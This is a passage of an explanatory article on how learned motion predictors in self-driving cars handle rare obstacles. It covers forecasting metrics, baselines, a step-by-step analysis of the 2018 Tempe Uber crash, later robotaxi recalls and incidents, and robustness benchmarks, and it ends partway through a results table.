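# Robustness of Learned Motion Predictors for Self-Driving Cars to Rare and Unexpected Obstacles

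## How a self-driving car forecasts the motion of others

In automated driving, motion prediction means estimating where the people, vehicles and loose objects around a car will be over the next few seconds. A self-driving car needs this estimate because it cannot stop or swerve instantly, so the path it picks now has to be clear when it gets there. Engineers call the model that makes these forecasts a motion predictor, or trajectory predictor, and nearly all current ones learn from recorded driving. Recordings suit this unusually well because the log already shows what a cyclist, for example, did in the six seconds after a given moment, so nobody has to enter the right answer by hand.

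The driving logs used to train motion predictors mostly show cars following lanes and contain very few deer, sprinting children or mattresses. Researchers use the term "long tail" for the many kinds of event that each occur very rarely. When a predictor encounters one, its input is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike its training data, and its forecasts can be badly wrong.

### From sensor data to a path

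Suppose a self-driving car (the ego vehicle) is following a cyclist down a two-lane street, and a parked van blocks the cyclist's way thirty metres ahead. A detector finds the cyclist in the latest laser scan and camera images and draws a three-dimensional box around them, labelled with an object class. A tracker links that box to the boxes from earlier scans to form a track, which is the recorded sequence of the cyclist's positions, speeds and headings. The motion predictor takes this track, the tracks of everyone else nearby and usually a map of the lanes, and forecasts that the cyclist will swing out around the van in about two seconds. The planner, which chooses the ego vehicle's path and speed, then slows the car to leave room.

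*Argoverse 2* (2023), which introduced one of the standard forecasting datasets, describes forecasts as the primary inputs to planning, so a forecasting error affects the car's actions almost directly. Detection and planning can also fail. If the detector misses a cyclist, there is no track and nothing to forecast. Even if the forecast is right, the planner may still try to pass with too little room. These failures can all lead to the same collision, but each needs a different fix. In *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), a set of tests in the driving simulator CARLA, a model correctly detected a vehicle blocking the road and then drove into it at full speed, so a better detector would not have helped. The 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, raises the same question of which stage failed.

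Forecasting benchmarks hide the effect of perception errors by giving the predictor more accurate tracks than it would get on the road. Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, built the tracks of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset after the drive, using software that had access to the whole recording, including later frames. In their comparison, an ordinary detector of the kind that runs on the car located vehicles much less accurately.

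### The task in symbols

The notation here follows Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles*. Let $x_i^t$ be the state of road user $i$ at time step $t$: its position, and often its speed, acceleration and heading. $X^t$ collects the states of all $N$ road users at that step. With the present at $t=0$, the predictor receives the last $H$ steps and forecasts the next $T$:

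$$X = (X^{-H+1}, \dots, X^0), \qquad \hat{Y} = M_\theta(X) \approx Y = (Y^1, \dots, Y^T)$$

Here $M_\theta$ is the model with learned parameters $\theta$, $\hat{Y}$ is its forecast, and $Y$ is what the road users actually did. Argoverse 2 has ten steps per second, with $H = 50$ past steps and $T = 60$ future steps, so the model receives five seconds of past motion and forecasts the next six.

A single forecast is seldom enough, because a car at a junction may turn or go straight, and a predicted path between the two would run over the kerb. Most predictors therefore output $K$ candidate futures with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ that sum to one. $K$ is usually six.

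### Displacement error and miss rate

The standard scores measure distance in metres. Write $y^t$ for the true position of one road user and $\hat{y}^t$ for the forecast position. Average displacement error (ADE) takes the mean distance over the whole forecast, and final displacement error (FDE) takes the distance at its end:

$$\mathrm{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{y}^t - y^t\rVert, \qquad \mathrm{FDE} = \lVert \hat{y}^T - y^T\rVert$$

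With $K$ candidates, the benchmarks score only the best one:

$$\mathrm{minADE}_K = \min_{k}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{y}_k^t - y^t\rVert, \qquad \mathrm{minFDE}_K = \min_{k}\lVert \hat{y}_k^T - y^T\rVert$$

Miss rate is the share of the $N$ scored road users for whom no candidate ended within a distance $r$ of the truth:

$$\mathrm{MR}_K = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\mathrm{minFDE}_K^{(i)} > r\right]$$

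The bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Argoverse 2 sets $r$ at two metres, while the Waymo dataset uses separate limits along and across the direction of travel, which widen with speed and time. Definitions of minADE also vary. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) computes it on the candidate with the most accurate endpoint, which may not be the one with the lowest average error.

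Best-of-$K$ scoring is generous, and Ettinger and colleagues showed that minADE improves artificially as a model makes more guesses. *A Unified Framework for Trajectory Prediction with Explicit Planning and Reaction Decomposition* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two models on Argoverse 2. The better one reaches a minADE of 0.61 m and misses 13% of road users when six guesses count, but its error is 1.48 m and its miss rate 55% when only its most probable guess counts. On the road, a planner cannot identify in advance which of the six guesses will turn out best. Some scores partly correct for this. Brier-minFDE, for instance, adds $(1-p)^2$ to the final error, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to its best guess.

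### The constant-velocity baseline

The simplest predictor involves no learning. It extends the current motion in a straight line. In the notation of *Road User Position Prediction in Urban Environments via Locally Weighted Learning* (2022), a road user at position $p$ with speed $s$ and direction $o$ will, after $h$ steps of length $\Delta$, be at

$$\hat{p}^{\,h} = p + s\,o\,h\Delta$$

The constant velocity model is harder to beat than it looks. In *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019) tested it on two datasets of pedestrians filmed on campuses and walking streets, forecasting 4.8 seconds ahead. Its average displacement error was 0.39 m, compared with 0.44 and 0.45 m for two then-leading neural networks. When they added random scatter to the walking direction, drew twenty guesses and scored only the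 most accurate, the error fell to 0.28 m. Because random scatter holds no information about pedestrians, the whole gain came from this best-of-$K$ scoring.

Learned predictors have since become more accurate than constant velocity, though for pedestrians the advantage stayed small for years. In *Snapshot* (2024), three strong general-purpose predictors reduced constant velocity's error of 0.719 m on Argoverse 2 pedestrians by at most 5.5 cm. On a larger set of pedestrian tracks, Chen and colleagues reported an error of 0.558 m for their own model in 2026, against 0.793 m for constant velocity. The advantage is larger for vehicles. Over the eight seconds of the Waymo dataset, constant velocity is off by an average of 11 m for vehicles and 1.55 m for pedestrians, while a learned model with six guesses is off by 1.34 m and 0.63 m. Part of that gap arises because Ettinger and colleagues favoured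 road users that did not hold a steady course when they selected the data.

The straight-line baseline is useful for judging learned predictors on rare obstacles because it uses no training data, so its forecasts don't depend on having seen similar objects before. If a learned predictor forecasts a running dog's motion less accurately than the baseline does, the patterns it learned from cars and people are making its forecast worse.

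### Open-loop tests, closed-loop tests and end-to-end models

All the scores so far come from open-loop tests, in which the model runs on a recording and its output does not affect what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the output affects how the car moves and therefore what it encounters next. For example, if the car brakes, a waiting pedestrian may decide to cross. Wang and colleagues warn that better forecasts in open-loop tests do not necessarily make the whole system drive better. However, closed-loop tests nearly always need a simulator, in which people and animals move as programmed. Gerstenecker and colleagues do not argue that their results carry over directly to real roads.

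The choice of test matters more now that some designs no longer use a chain of separate components. Much of the research of 2025 and 2026 concerns end-to-end models, which map sensor data to the car's own path. Wang and colleagues distinguish two types. A monolithic model goes from pixels to path without any intermediate output, so any forecasting it does is implicit and nobody can inspect its forecast for a cyclist, for example. A modular end-to-end model keeps detection, forecasting and planning as distinct parts but trains them together, so that training on errors in the final path also corrects the forecasting part. The examples in *Not All Agents Matter* (2026) include UniAD, which joins the three parts in a single network through shared internal representations, and GenAD, which generates the motion of others and the car's own path jointly.

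Industry has also moved toward combining forecasting with planning. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one decoder forecasts the motion of other road users and generates the car's path, which a separate onboard layer then checks. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) lists "driving actions" and "agent predictions" as outputs of that decoder.

In work on end-to-end models, displacement error usually compares the ego vehicle's planned path with the path in the recording, so it does not directly measure forecasts of how others will move. It is also a weak guide to good driving. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared 19 models on *WOD-E2E*, a Waymo dataset of 4,021 difficult driving segments, by displacement error and by how closely their paths matched ones that human raters had scored. The two measures agreed only mildly, and one model with among the lowest displacement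 errors scored well below most of the others on the raters' measure.

An error anywhere inside the model may also produce a bad path. The seven learned models in Fail2Drive help narrow down the source because their inputs differ. TCP and SimLingo use a single front camera, UniAD, Orion and HiP-AD use six cameras, and TransFuser++ combines camera and laser scanner data. PlanT 2.0 receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator, so detection errors cannot cause its collisions.

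### What each kind of obstacle breaks

Animals are hard to forecast because they do not fit the usual object classes and their habits are unfamiliar. The forecasting task in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset covers only vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, and the end-to-end dataset of Xu and colleagues puts animals in one category with furniture and debris. In Fail2Drive's simulated tests, HiP-AD was more likely to detect an animal as a pedestrian if it had clearly visible, human-like legs. It often misclassified pigs and crocodiles or failed to detect them. An undetected animal gets no forecast, while a deer misclassified as a pedestrian gets one based on how people walk, even though deer can bolt. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) mentions a few recent deadly incidents involving pets on real roads.

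A pedestrian who steps out from between parked vans belongs to a familiar class, but the car has almost no track of them. The vans block the car's view (an occlusion), so half a second after the pedestrian appears, the car has only five positions, while an Argoverse 2 model normally receives fifty. Hagenus and colleagues point out that with late detection, only the most recent observation may be available. Datasets differ in how well they prepare a model for such short tracks. *Streaming Real-Time Trajectory Prediction Using Endpoint-Aware Modeling* (2026) gives the history as five seconds in Argoverse 2, one second in the Waymo dataset, and two seconds in nuScenes, which has only two readings a second. Argoverse 2 also scores only road users whom the car observed for the full eleven seconds, so the pedestrian hidden by the vans cannot count towards a model's score.

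A misleading track is probably a harder problem than a short one. Schöller and colleagues found that neural networks forecast just as accurately without the longer past, at least for people who were already walking. But someone standing at the kerb has a speed of zero, so a constant-velocity model predicts that they will stay there for the whole forecast, even if they are about to cross.

The motion of debris depends on physical forces such as friction rather than on traffic rules. Suppose a ladder slides off a truck at 20 m/s and the friction coefficient between ladder and road is 0.5. The ladder slows by about 4.9 m/s every second and stops after roughly four seconds and 41 m. A predictor that assumes constant velocity would place it at 82 m by then. A predictor that relies on the lane map may do no better, since it has learned that things moving at 20 m/s follow lanes and keep going. Wang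 and colleagues describe one way around this problem, called occupancy forecasting, in which the model divides the scene into a grid and estimates the probability that something will fill each cell. The model then doesn't need to detect and track the ladder as a separate object.

### Why averages hide rare failures

Suppose a test set holds 10,000 scenes. In 9,970 ordinary ones the displacement error is 0.6 m, and in 30 rare ones it is 6 m, enough to put a pedestrian in the wrong lane. The mean is

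$$\frac{9{,}970 \times 0.6 + 30 \times 6}{10{,}000} = 0.616\ \text{m}$$

If one team halves the error in the rare scenes, to 3 m, the mean error drops to 0.607 m. Another team could reach the same mean by leaving the rare scenes alone and reducing the error of every ordinary forecast by 9 mm. Miss rate is hardly more sensitive to the rare scenes, because misses in all thirty would add only 0.3 percentage points.

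Thirty rare scenes in 10,000 is also a high figure. Xu and colleagues put the long-tail scenes they sought at less than 0.03% of driving, or fewer than three in 10,000. Even with three, halving the error on those scenes lowers the mean error only from 0.6016 to 0.6007 m, and both round to 0.60 on a leaderboard with two decimals.

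## Finding where the forecast failed in a crash record

Because rare failures barely affect averages, much of what outsiders know about them comes from individual crashes. A good crash record shows what each part of the system output at each moment, so a reader can tell a bad forecast from a missed detection or a late reaction. Few public records are that detailed. The record of the 2018 Tempe crash is unusually full, but the records of most later collisions point to a single stage or to none.

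### The procedure

An investigator can follow the data through the system and ask five questions in order.

1. Did the car detect the object? The answer needs a time and a distance, because a detection two metres from the bumper is of little use.
2. Did it keep a track? Sensors can follow an object without a gap while the software keeps starting new tracks, and each restart throws away the recorded motion.
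3. Did it assign the right class? Many predictors expect different motion from a pedestrian, a cyclist and a car.
4. Did the forecast match what the object then did? What counts is the forecast for the place where the two paths met, since a small average error can still put a pedestrian on the wrong side of a lane line.
5. Did the planner act on the forecast in time?

All five answers depend on a deadline. A forecast that becomes correct half a second before impact is correct too late, so the investigator needs to know the last moment at which braking could still have stopped the car. A car travelling at speed $v$ and braking at a constant deceleration $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop. Without braking, it would cover that distance in

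$$t_b = \frac{v}{2a}$$

so braking has to begin at least $t_b$ seconds before impact. Deceleration also takes time to build. If it grows at a steady rate $j$ (engineers call this rate the jerk) until it reaches $a$, the deadline moves earlier:

$$t_b = \frac{v}{2a} + \frac{a}{2j} - \frac{a^3}{24\,j^2 v}$$

The last term is tiny at ordinary road speeds.

A useful test is to correct one stage's output, rerun the log and see whether the car still crashes. Finding the earliest stage with a wrong output is less useful, because later stages may have had their own faults. For example, a predictor that receives the wrong class can still forecast well if it relies mostly on observed motion. The test is hard to run on a monolithic end-to-end model, which may have no track, class or forecast to correct.

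### Tempe, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving system was heading north through Tempe at about 44 mph. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road ahead, where there was no crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a timeline from the car's data. Apart from the initial radar reading, all the classes below came from lidar, the laser scanner on the roof.

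| Seconds before impact | Class | Forecast | Response to her |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between static and left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static | None |
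| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her on the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering plan fails; braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert sounds; gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | | | Human operator takes the wheel |

Detection worked. The radar picked her up 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was nearly 110 m away, and the system reported no sensor faults.

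The sensors tracked the woman until the crash, but the software discarded her recorded positions every time it reclassified her. Without those positions it could not work out which way she was moving, so it usually forecast that she would stay where she was. Once a classification had lasted a few tenths of a second, the software again forecast that she would move, but then it reclassified her.

Uber's software never classified the woman crossing the road as a pedestrian. It assigned each object a likely goal based on its class and used that goal to predict the object's movement. It expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane, which is why it repeatedly forecast that she would travel up the road instead of across it. It assigned no goal to objects classed as "other" and treated them as static, so it ignored them as obstacles unless they were already directly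 in the car's path.

Even the correct class might not have saved her. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could forecast a crossing from their observed speed, but only if it had classified them as pedestrians continuously. If it had labeled her a pedestrian 2.6 seconds before impact and dropped the label at 1.5 seconds, its first forecast would probably still have been static. A constant-velocity forecast from one unbroken track, with no class, would probably have placed her in the car's lane much sooner.

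### The last moment to brake

Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s². At 44 mph (19.7 m/s), the simple formula gives a deadline for braking of 1.4 seconds before impact. But Uber also limited the jerk to 5 m/s³, so the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach full deceleration, which moves the deadline to about 2.1 seconds before impact.

At 2.1 seconds before impact, the predictor still forecast, as it had at 2.5 seconds, that a bicycle would travel along the next lane. The planner therefore had no reason to brake, although this was the last moment when it could have stopped the car within its own braking limits. The car was slowing slightly, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

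The plan at 1.5 seconds failed for the same reason. The system now treated her as a static object partly in its lane and planned to pass on her right. She was walking to the right, and 0.3 seconds later the gap had closed.

From 1.2 seconds before impact, the forecast was right, but the system responded badly. Uber had worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily, so when the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. If the permitted braking still could not prevent the crash after that second, the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. It was not designed to brake as hard as possible just to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

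At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 m away. Braking at once, without the lost second, would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph if the car had stayed within both limits. With the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have fallen to about 23 mph. The tyres would have allowed harder braking, since Tempe police put the achievable deceleration on that road at 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s². That moves the simple deadline to 1.1 seconds. In theory, then, the car could still just have stopped when the forecast became correct, but only if its brakes had reached full force instantly.

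The SUV could also have missed the woman by slowing down enough to give her time to get across, without stopping. It had Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system switched that off whenever it was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking on, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The SUV would have started to brake 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided her in 17 of the variations. In the other three, it would have hit her at less than 10 mph. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic because the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

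The NTSB identified the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. She looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. The board listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. The finding about the operator is compatible with a forecasting failure, since Uber relied on her to catch such errors.

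### What Uber changed, and how far the case carries over

The Tempe predictor was partly hand-designed. Engineers wrote the rules that "other" objects stay put and that a change of class erases an object's track. The crash is therefore poor evidence of how a network trained on driving logs would have forecast the same woman's motion. It is more useful for studying how perception errors affect prediction, because a learned predictor that receives a broken track or an unstable class also has to forecast from bad input.

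NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical annex to the investigation, lists the changes Uber had made when it returned to public roads in December 2018. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object. Uber had also removed the one-second suppression, allowed emergency braking even when it could only make a crash less severe, and raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. Volvo's own emergency braking now stayed on.

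The higher jerk limit alone moves the braking deadline from 2.1 to about 1.6 seconds before impact. At 1.6 seconds the old software was still forecasting a bicycle in the next lane, so faster braking without a better forecast would not have stopped the car in time.

Uber also reran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. It reported that the new version classified the woman correctly at 88 m, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, forecast that she would cross the car's path, and began controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact. This is the rerun test from the procedure, but it tested several changes at once, so the result does not show how much of the improvement came from keeping the track and how much from better classification. Uber was also evaluating its own fix on the same crash the fix was designed to prevent.

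### Recalls that name forecasting

Companies seldom publish a timeline like the one from Tempe. Some of the clearest later evidence comes from recalls, because a manufacturer that recalls vehicles in the United States must describe the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle along the center turn lane. Part of the pickup stuck out into the lane to the right. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody. Waymo wrote in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which covered 444 vehicles, that its software may have wrongly predicted the motion of a vehicle towed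 in this way.

Waymo did not publish the forecast or explain the error further, but its description suggests a mechanism. Waymo stresses that the pickup stayed at an angle to the tow truck instead of following in line behind it. Vehicles nearly always move in the direction they point, forwards or backwards. A predictor that has learned this would expect the pickup to veer off along its own axis and perhaps clear the lane. A constant-velocity baseline, which extends the observed motion in a straight line, would have kept the forecast on the pickup's actual path. If this reading is right, training made the forecast worse than that baseline.

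Two Waymo cars hit the same truck minutes apart, which would be a strange coincidence for human drivers. The cars presumably ran much the same software and made the same mistake when they met the same input. An error that a single car would almost never have a chance to make can therefore recur quickly across a fleet.

Cruise, which then ran robotaxis in San Francisco, had reported a different forecasting error that spring. On 23 March 2023, an articulated city bus pulled out from a stop in front of one of its cars. The car had detected both sections of the bus and classified it as a vehicle that could bend. As the bus moved into the lane, its rear section hid the front one, and then the bus slowed down. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the software predicted that the rear section would follow the hidden front section, which it treated as still moving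 forward. The car began braking too late and hit the back of the bus at about 10 mph (Cruise, *Why we do AV recalls*).

The rear section was visible to the car the whole time and was slowing down, but the predictor gave more weight to an assumption about something the car could no longer see. Cruise traced the fault to a software release of 12 January 2023, ten weeks before the crash, and installed a fix on all 300 affected systems two days after the crash. A predictor can evidently lose an ability in an update, so an evaluation of last year's version is only limited evidence about this year's.

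In Las Vegas on 8 April 2025, an empty robotaxi belonging to Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, collided with a passenger car. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes the underlying defect. When another vehicle crept out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stopped, the software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the vehicle would keep going. The robotaxi might then plan its path around that prediction. This was the opposite of the error in Tempe, where the system forecast that a moving person would stand still.

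"Confident" here refers to the probabilities that a predictor assigns to its candidate futures. If it gives 95% to "pulls out" and 5% to "stops", a planner may reasonably prepare for the first and leave too little room for the second. At 60% and 40%, there would be more reason to slow down, even though the most probable candidate is still wrong. These numbers are illustrative because Zoox did not publish the real ones.

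Zoox found through simulation that the problem led to collisions only above 40 mph. That fits the deadline calculation, in which a car braking at 7 m/s² must start about 1.3 seconds before impact at 40 mph but only 0.8 seconds before at 25 mph. The extra half second at 25 mph may be enough for the predictor to correct its forecast once the other car has visibly stopped. A log of slow driving could therefore contain the same wrong forecast many times and no crashes.

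All three recalls involve vehicles that the cars had detected. The recalls support the claim that forecasting fails on unusual objects and movements, but they are not direct evidence about animals, debris or people who step out suddenly.

### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., an unoccupied Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica. She had minor injuries. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account based partly on video, reports that she was in the last of five vehicles queuing in the opposite lane. She got out through the right rear door, on the side facing away from the Waymo car's lane, then moved to the front of her vehicle and crossed quickly through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about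 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked hard, slowing from about 17 mph to under 6 mph by the time it hit her. The company compares this favourably with an attentive human driver. If its account is accurate, detection and braking worked, and no stage clearly failed after she came into view.

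Nobody has published the car's deceleration, but if it was 7 m/s², the car would have needed 0.7 seconds and 3.6 m to slow from 17 to 6 mph. At ten sensor readings a second, it would have recorded about seven positions of the child by the moment of impact, and perhaps one or two when it decided to brake. No predictor can forecast much from a track that short. On the same assumption, though, another half metre of braking would have stopped the car. At its original speed, the car covered that distance in about 0.07 seconds, so reacting that much earlier could have prevented the contact.

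A larger gain would have required the car to act before she was visible. A queue of cars outside a school at drop-off time is a strong sign that a child may step out between them, and a car can respond by slowing near the blocked view. It is unknown whether the Waymo car made any such forecast. NHTSA opened an investigation on 28 January with *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), and is examining whether the car exercised appropriate caution given the school, the hour and the children nearby. The document mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles.

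The NTSB wrote on 3 March 2026 that all aspects of the crash remained under investigation. Neither agency appears to have published a conclusion by early December 2026, so Waymo is still the only source for the claim that the car detected her immediately.

The mandatory crash report does not show where the forecast failed. NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report certain collisions, and Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-13850* (2026) reproduces the report on the Santa Monica crash. It describes the SUV, the child emerging from behind it, the hard braking and the contact. It does not say when the car first detected the child, first classified her correctly, first forecast that she would enter its lane, or commanded braking. Those four times would answer most of the five questions.

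### Animals and debris

The record of the best-documented animal collision of 2025 has the same gap. Late on 27 October, a Waymo car in San Francisco killed KitKat, a shop cat well known in the neighbourhood. Waymo said the cat had darted under the car as it was pulling away, according to Mission Local's *Waymo confirms its car killed KitKat, Mission bodega cat* (2025). But security footage described by Mission Local (2025) shows the cat under the car, near the front right tyre, for about 25 seconds before the car drove off, so its movement may not have been too sudden for a predictor to catch. SFist's *Newly Released Video Shows Moment Bodega Cat Was Killed on 16th Street* (2025) adds that a passer-by was crouching at the front of the car seconds before it left, trying to help.

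Twenty-five seconds is a long time in motion prediction, so speed was not the problem. Three explanations remain open. The sensors may never have registered the cat. They may have registered it on the pavement, and the software may have dropped the track once the cat disappeared under the bodywork. Or the system may have kept the track and wrongly forecast that the cat would move away. In a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Waymo's spokeswoman said the car's own video matched the shop's footage. The company has therefore seen the camera footage, but the public accounts do not include how the software interpreted it. One witness suggested putting sensors under the cars, which would help only if one of the first two explanations is correct.

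A Zoox recall shows that a stationary car can lose track of something beside it. On 8 May 2025, a person on an electric scooter ran into a stopped Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell next to it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the person. Zoox explained in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) that its vehicles could start moving without continuing to detect someone lying right beside them. This was a failure of detection and tracking, so a better motion predictor would have made no difference. KitKat's death may have involved a similar failure, but nothing published confirms it.

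Other animal collisions are even less well documented. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* (2026) mentions that another Waymo car struck a small unleashed dog after KitKat's death, but gives no details that bear on the cause. *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars ‘pet destroyers’* (Price, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Musk was attacking Waymo over the subject while promoting a Tesla update for detecting animals in difficult conditions at night. The update concerns detection, and criticism from a competitor is not evidence of which stage of Waymo's system failed.

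Reports about debris are easy to misread because a search for collisions with loose objects also turns up crashes in which the automated system may have done nothing wrong. In July 2026 in Miami Beach, a passenger car making a U-turn hit a cyclist and threw the bicycle into the front of a Waymo car. According to the narrative quoted in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, the Waymo car was already stationary by then, so it could have done little even with a perfect forecast of the bicycle's path.

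In New Orleans that September, another Waymo car was steering left around debris on a narrow, damaged street when its test driver took over and then hit a traffic cone and a fire hydrant. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Zeekr Rt) was involved in a crash* quotes the company's report that automation was off at impact. The driver may have taken over because the car was about to make a mistake, or may have turned a safe manoeuvre into a crash. The report does not include the car's planned path at the moment of takeover, which would help to show which of these happened.

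The public account of an incident on a flooded road in San Antonio is more useful, although water is not an object whose motion a car tracks. In late April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into the flooded section. *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles* (Hawkins, 2026) reports the company's explanation that the car detected the water and identified that it might be too deep, but only slowed down and kept going. If that explanation is right, the failure was the decision to continue, and neither a better detector nor a better forecast would have kept the car out of the water.

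## Measuring the loss of accuracy on recorded driving

Public crash reports seldom include the predictor's forecast, so developers and evaluators mostly look for failures with open-loop tests on recorded driving. Since a plain average hides rare failures, they can score hard scenes separately, disturb the predictor's inputs, or re-split the data so that the test contains combinations missing from training. The main result from each method supports a narrower conclusion than readers might assume.

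### Scoring hard scenes separately

In the earlier example, halving the 6 m error in 30 rare scenes out of 10,000 lowered the overall mean error by only 9 mm. The mean error over those 30 scenes alone fell by 3 m. Evaluators call such a subset a slice, and the main difficulty in scoring one is deciding which scenes belong in it.

Some schemes rank test cases by the error of a straight-line forecast. UniTraj, a 2024 framework for training and comparing predictors, and *LongComp* (Stoler, Francis and Oh, 2025) both measure difficulty this way. They run a linear Kalman filter, a standard method that estimates an object's position and speed from noisy readings and then extends its motion, and average its errors at 2, 4 and 6 seconds ahead. Other schemes rank scenes by how close road users came to colliding, for example by how many seconds apart two of them would reach the point where their paths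 cross.

Slices show where a predictor is weak, but a "hard" slice chosen by Kalman difficulty may contain mostly ordinary driving. This measure selects scenes where straight-line forecasts fail, so the slice includes a car that approaches a junction at a steady speed and turns left, but leaves out a dog that trots straight across the road. The selection also puts the constant-velocity baseline at a disadvantage, so beating it on this slice proves little.

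The average error on a small slice is also noisy. If the errors in the 30 rare scenes have a standard deviation of 4 m, their mean has a standard error of about 0.7 m, so a real 10% improvement would be indistinguishable from noise. Evaluators can also select only from scenes the cars recorded, and Stoler and colleagues point out that logs contain near-critical scenes but lack truly safety-critical ones. With the usual random split, the training set also contains many scenes like the hard ones in the test set, so the result reflects how difficult the scenes are more than how new they are to the model.

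### Bending the road

An evaluator with too few rare scenes can make more by altering ordinary ones. Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, bent the road in scenes from the first Argoverse dataset, where a model receives two seconds of a vehicle's motion and forecasts the next three. With the vehicle heading along the $x$-axis, they moved each map point $(s_x, s_y)$ sideways:

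$$\tilde{s} = \big(s_x,\; s_y + f(s_x - b)\big)$$

The function $f$ is zero for negative values, so the road keeps its shape up to $b = 5$ m and then follows a single turn, a double turn or a ripple. To keep each scene drivable, the researchers slowed any vehicle going too fast for the new bend. The maximum speed on a curve of radius $R$ is $v_{\max} = \sqrt{\mu g R}$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\mu$ is the friction coefficient, set at 0.7. A 20 m radius allows 11.7 m/s, or about 26 mph. For each scene, they then searched for the bend that put the most forecast points off the road.

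On the original roads, the three learned models produced an off-road forecast in at most 2% of scenes, mostly because of errors in the map. On the worst bends, the rates were 63%, 66% and 82%. A rule-based model that followed lane centres stayed on the road in practically every scene, so the bends were possible to drive.

Bahari and colleagues suspect that the learned models relied on a shortcut, a cue that works in the training data but is not the real reason for the correct answer. In most recordings, a vehicle's past motion is enough to predict where it will go, so a model can score well while largely ignoring the map. The altered scenes removed that cue. After further training on such scenes, the predictions of one model, LaneGCN, left the road in 46% of them instead of 66%, and its displacement error on the original scenes stayed the same. The training helped, but the model still failed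 often on the kinds of bend it had been trained on.

The 66% is the share of scenes for which a deliberate search found at least one bend that made LaneGCN predict a path off the road. It is not the share of real roads on which the model fails. Bahari and colleagues found similar real places in New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico where the model's predictions also left the road, but they gave only examples and did not report a failure rate.

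### Missing maps, late detection and wrong headings

Muñoz Sánchez, Silvas and colleagues (2023) based the disturbances in *Robustness Benchmark of Road User Trajectory Prediction Models for Automated Driving* on faults they had encountered when running predictors in a real vehicle. They removed the map, kept only the latest observation of the road user, or rotated the road user's last recorded heading by 90 degrees. They tested on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, using one second of past motion to predict the next eight seconds.

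Besides constant velocity, the tests covered an LSTM, a type of neural network for sequences, which received only the road user's own track. MotionCNN and MultiPath++ also received the map and the surrounding traffic. The table gives the minADE in metres. The number after an arrow is the error after retraining on the original data plus a disturbed copy.

| Model | Undisturbed | No map | One observation | Heading off by 90° |
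| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
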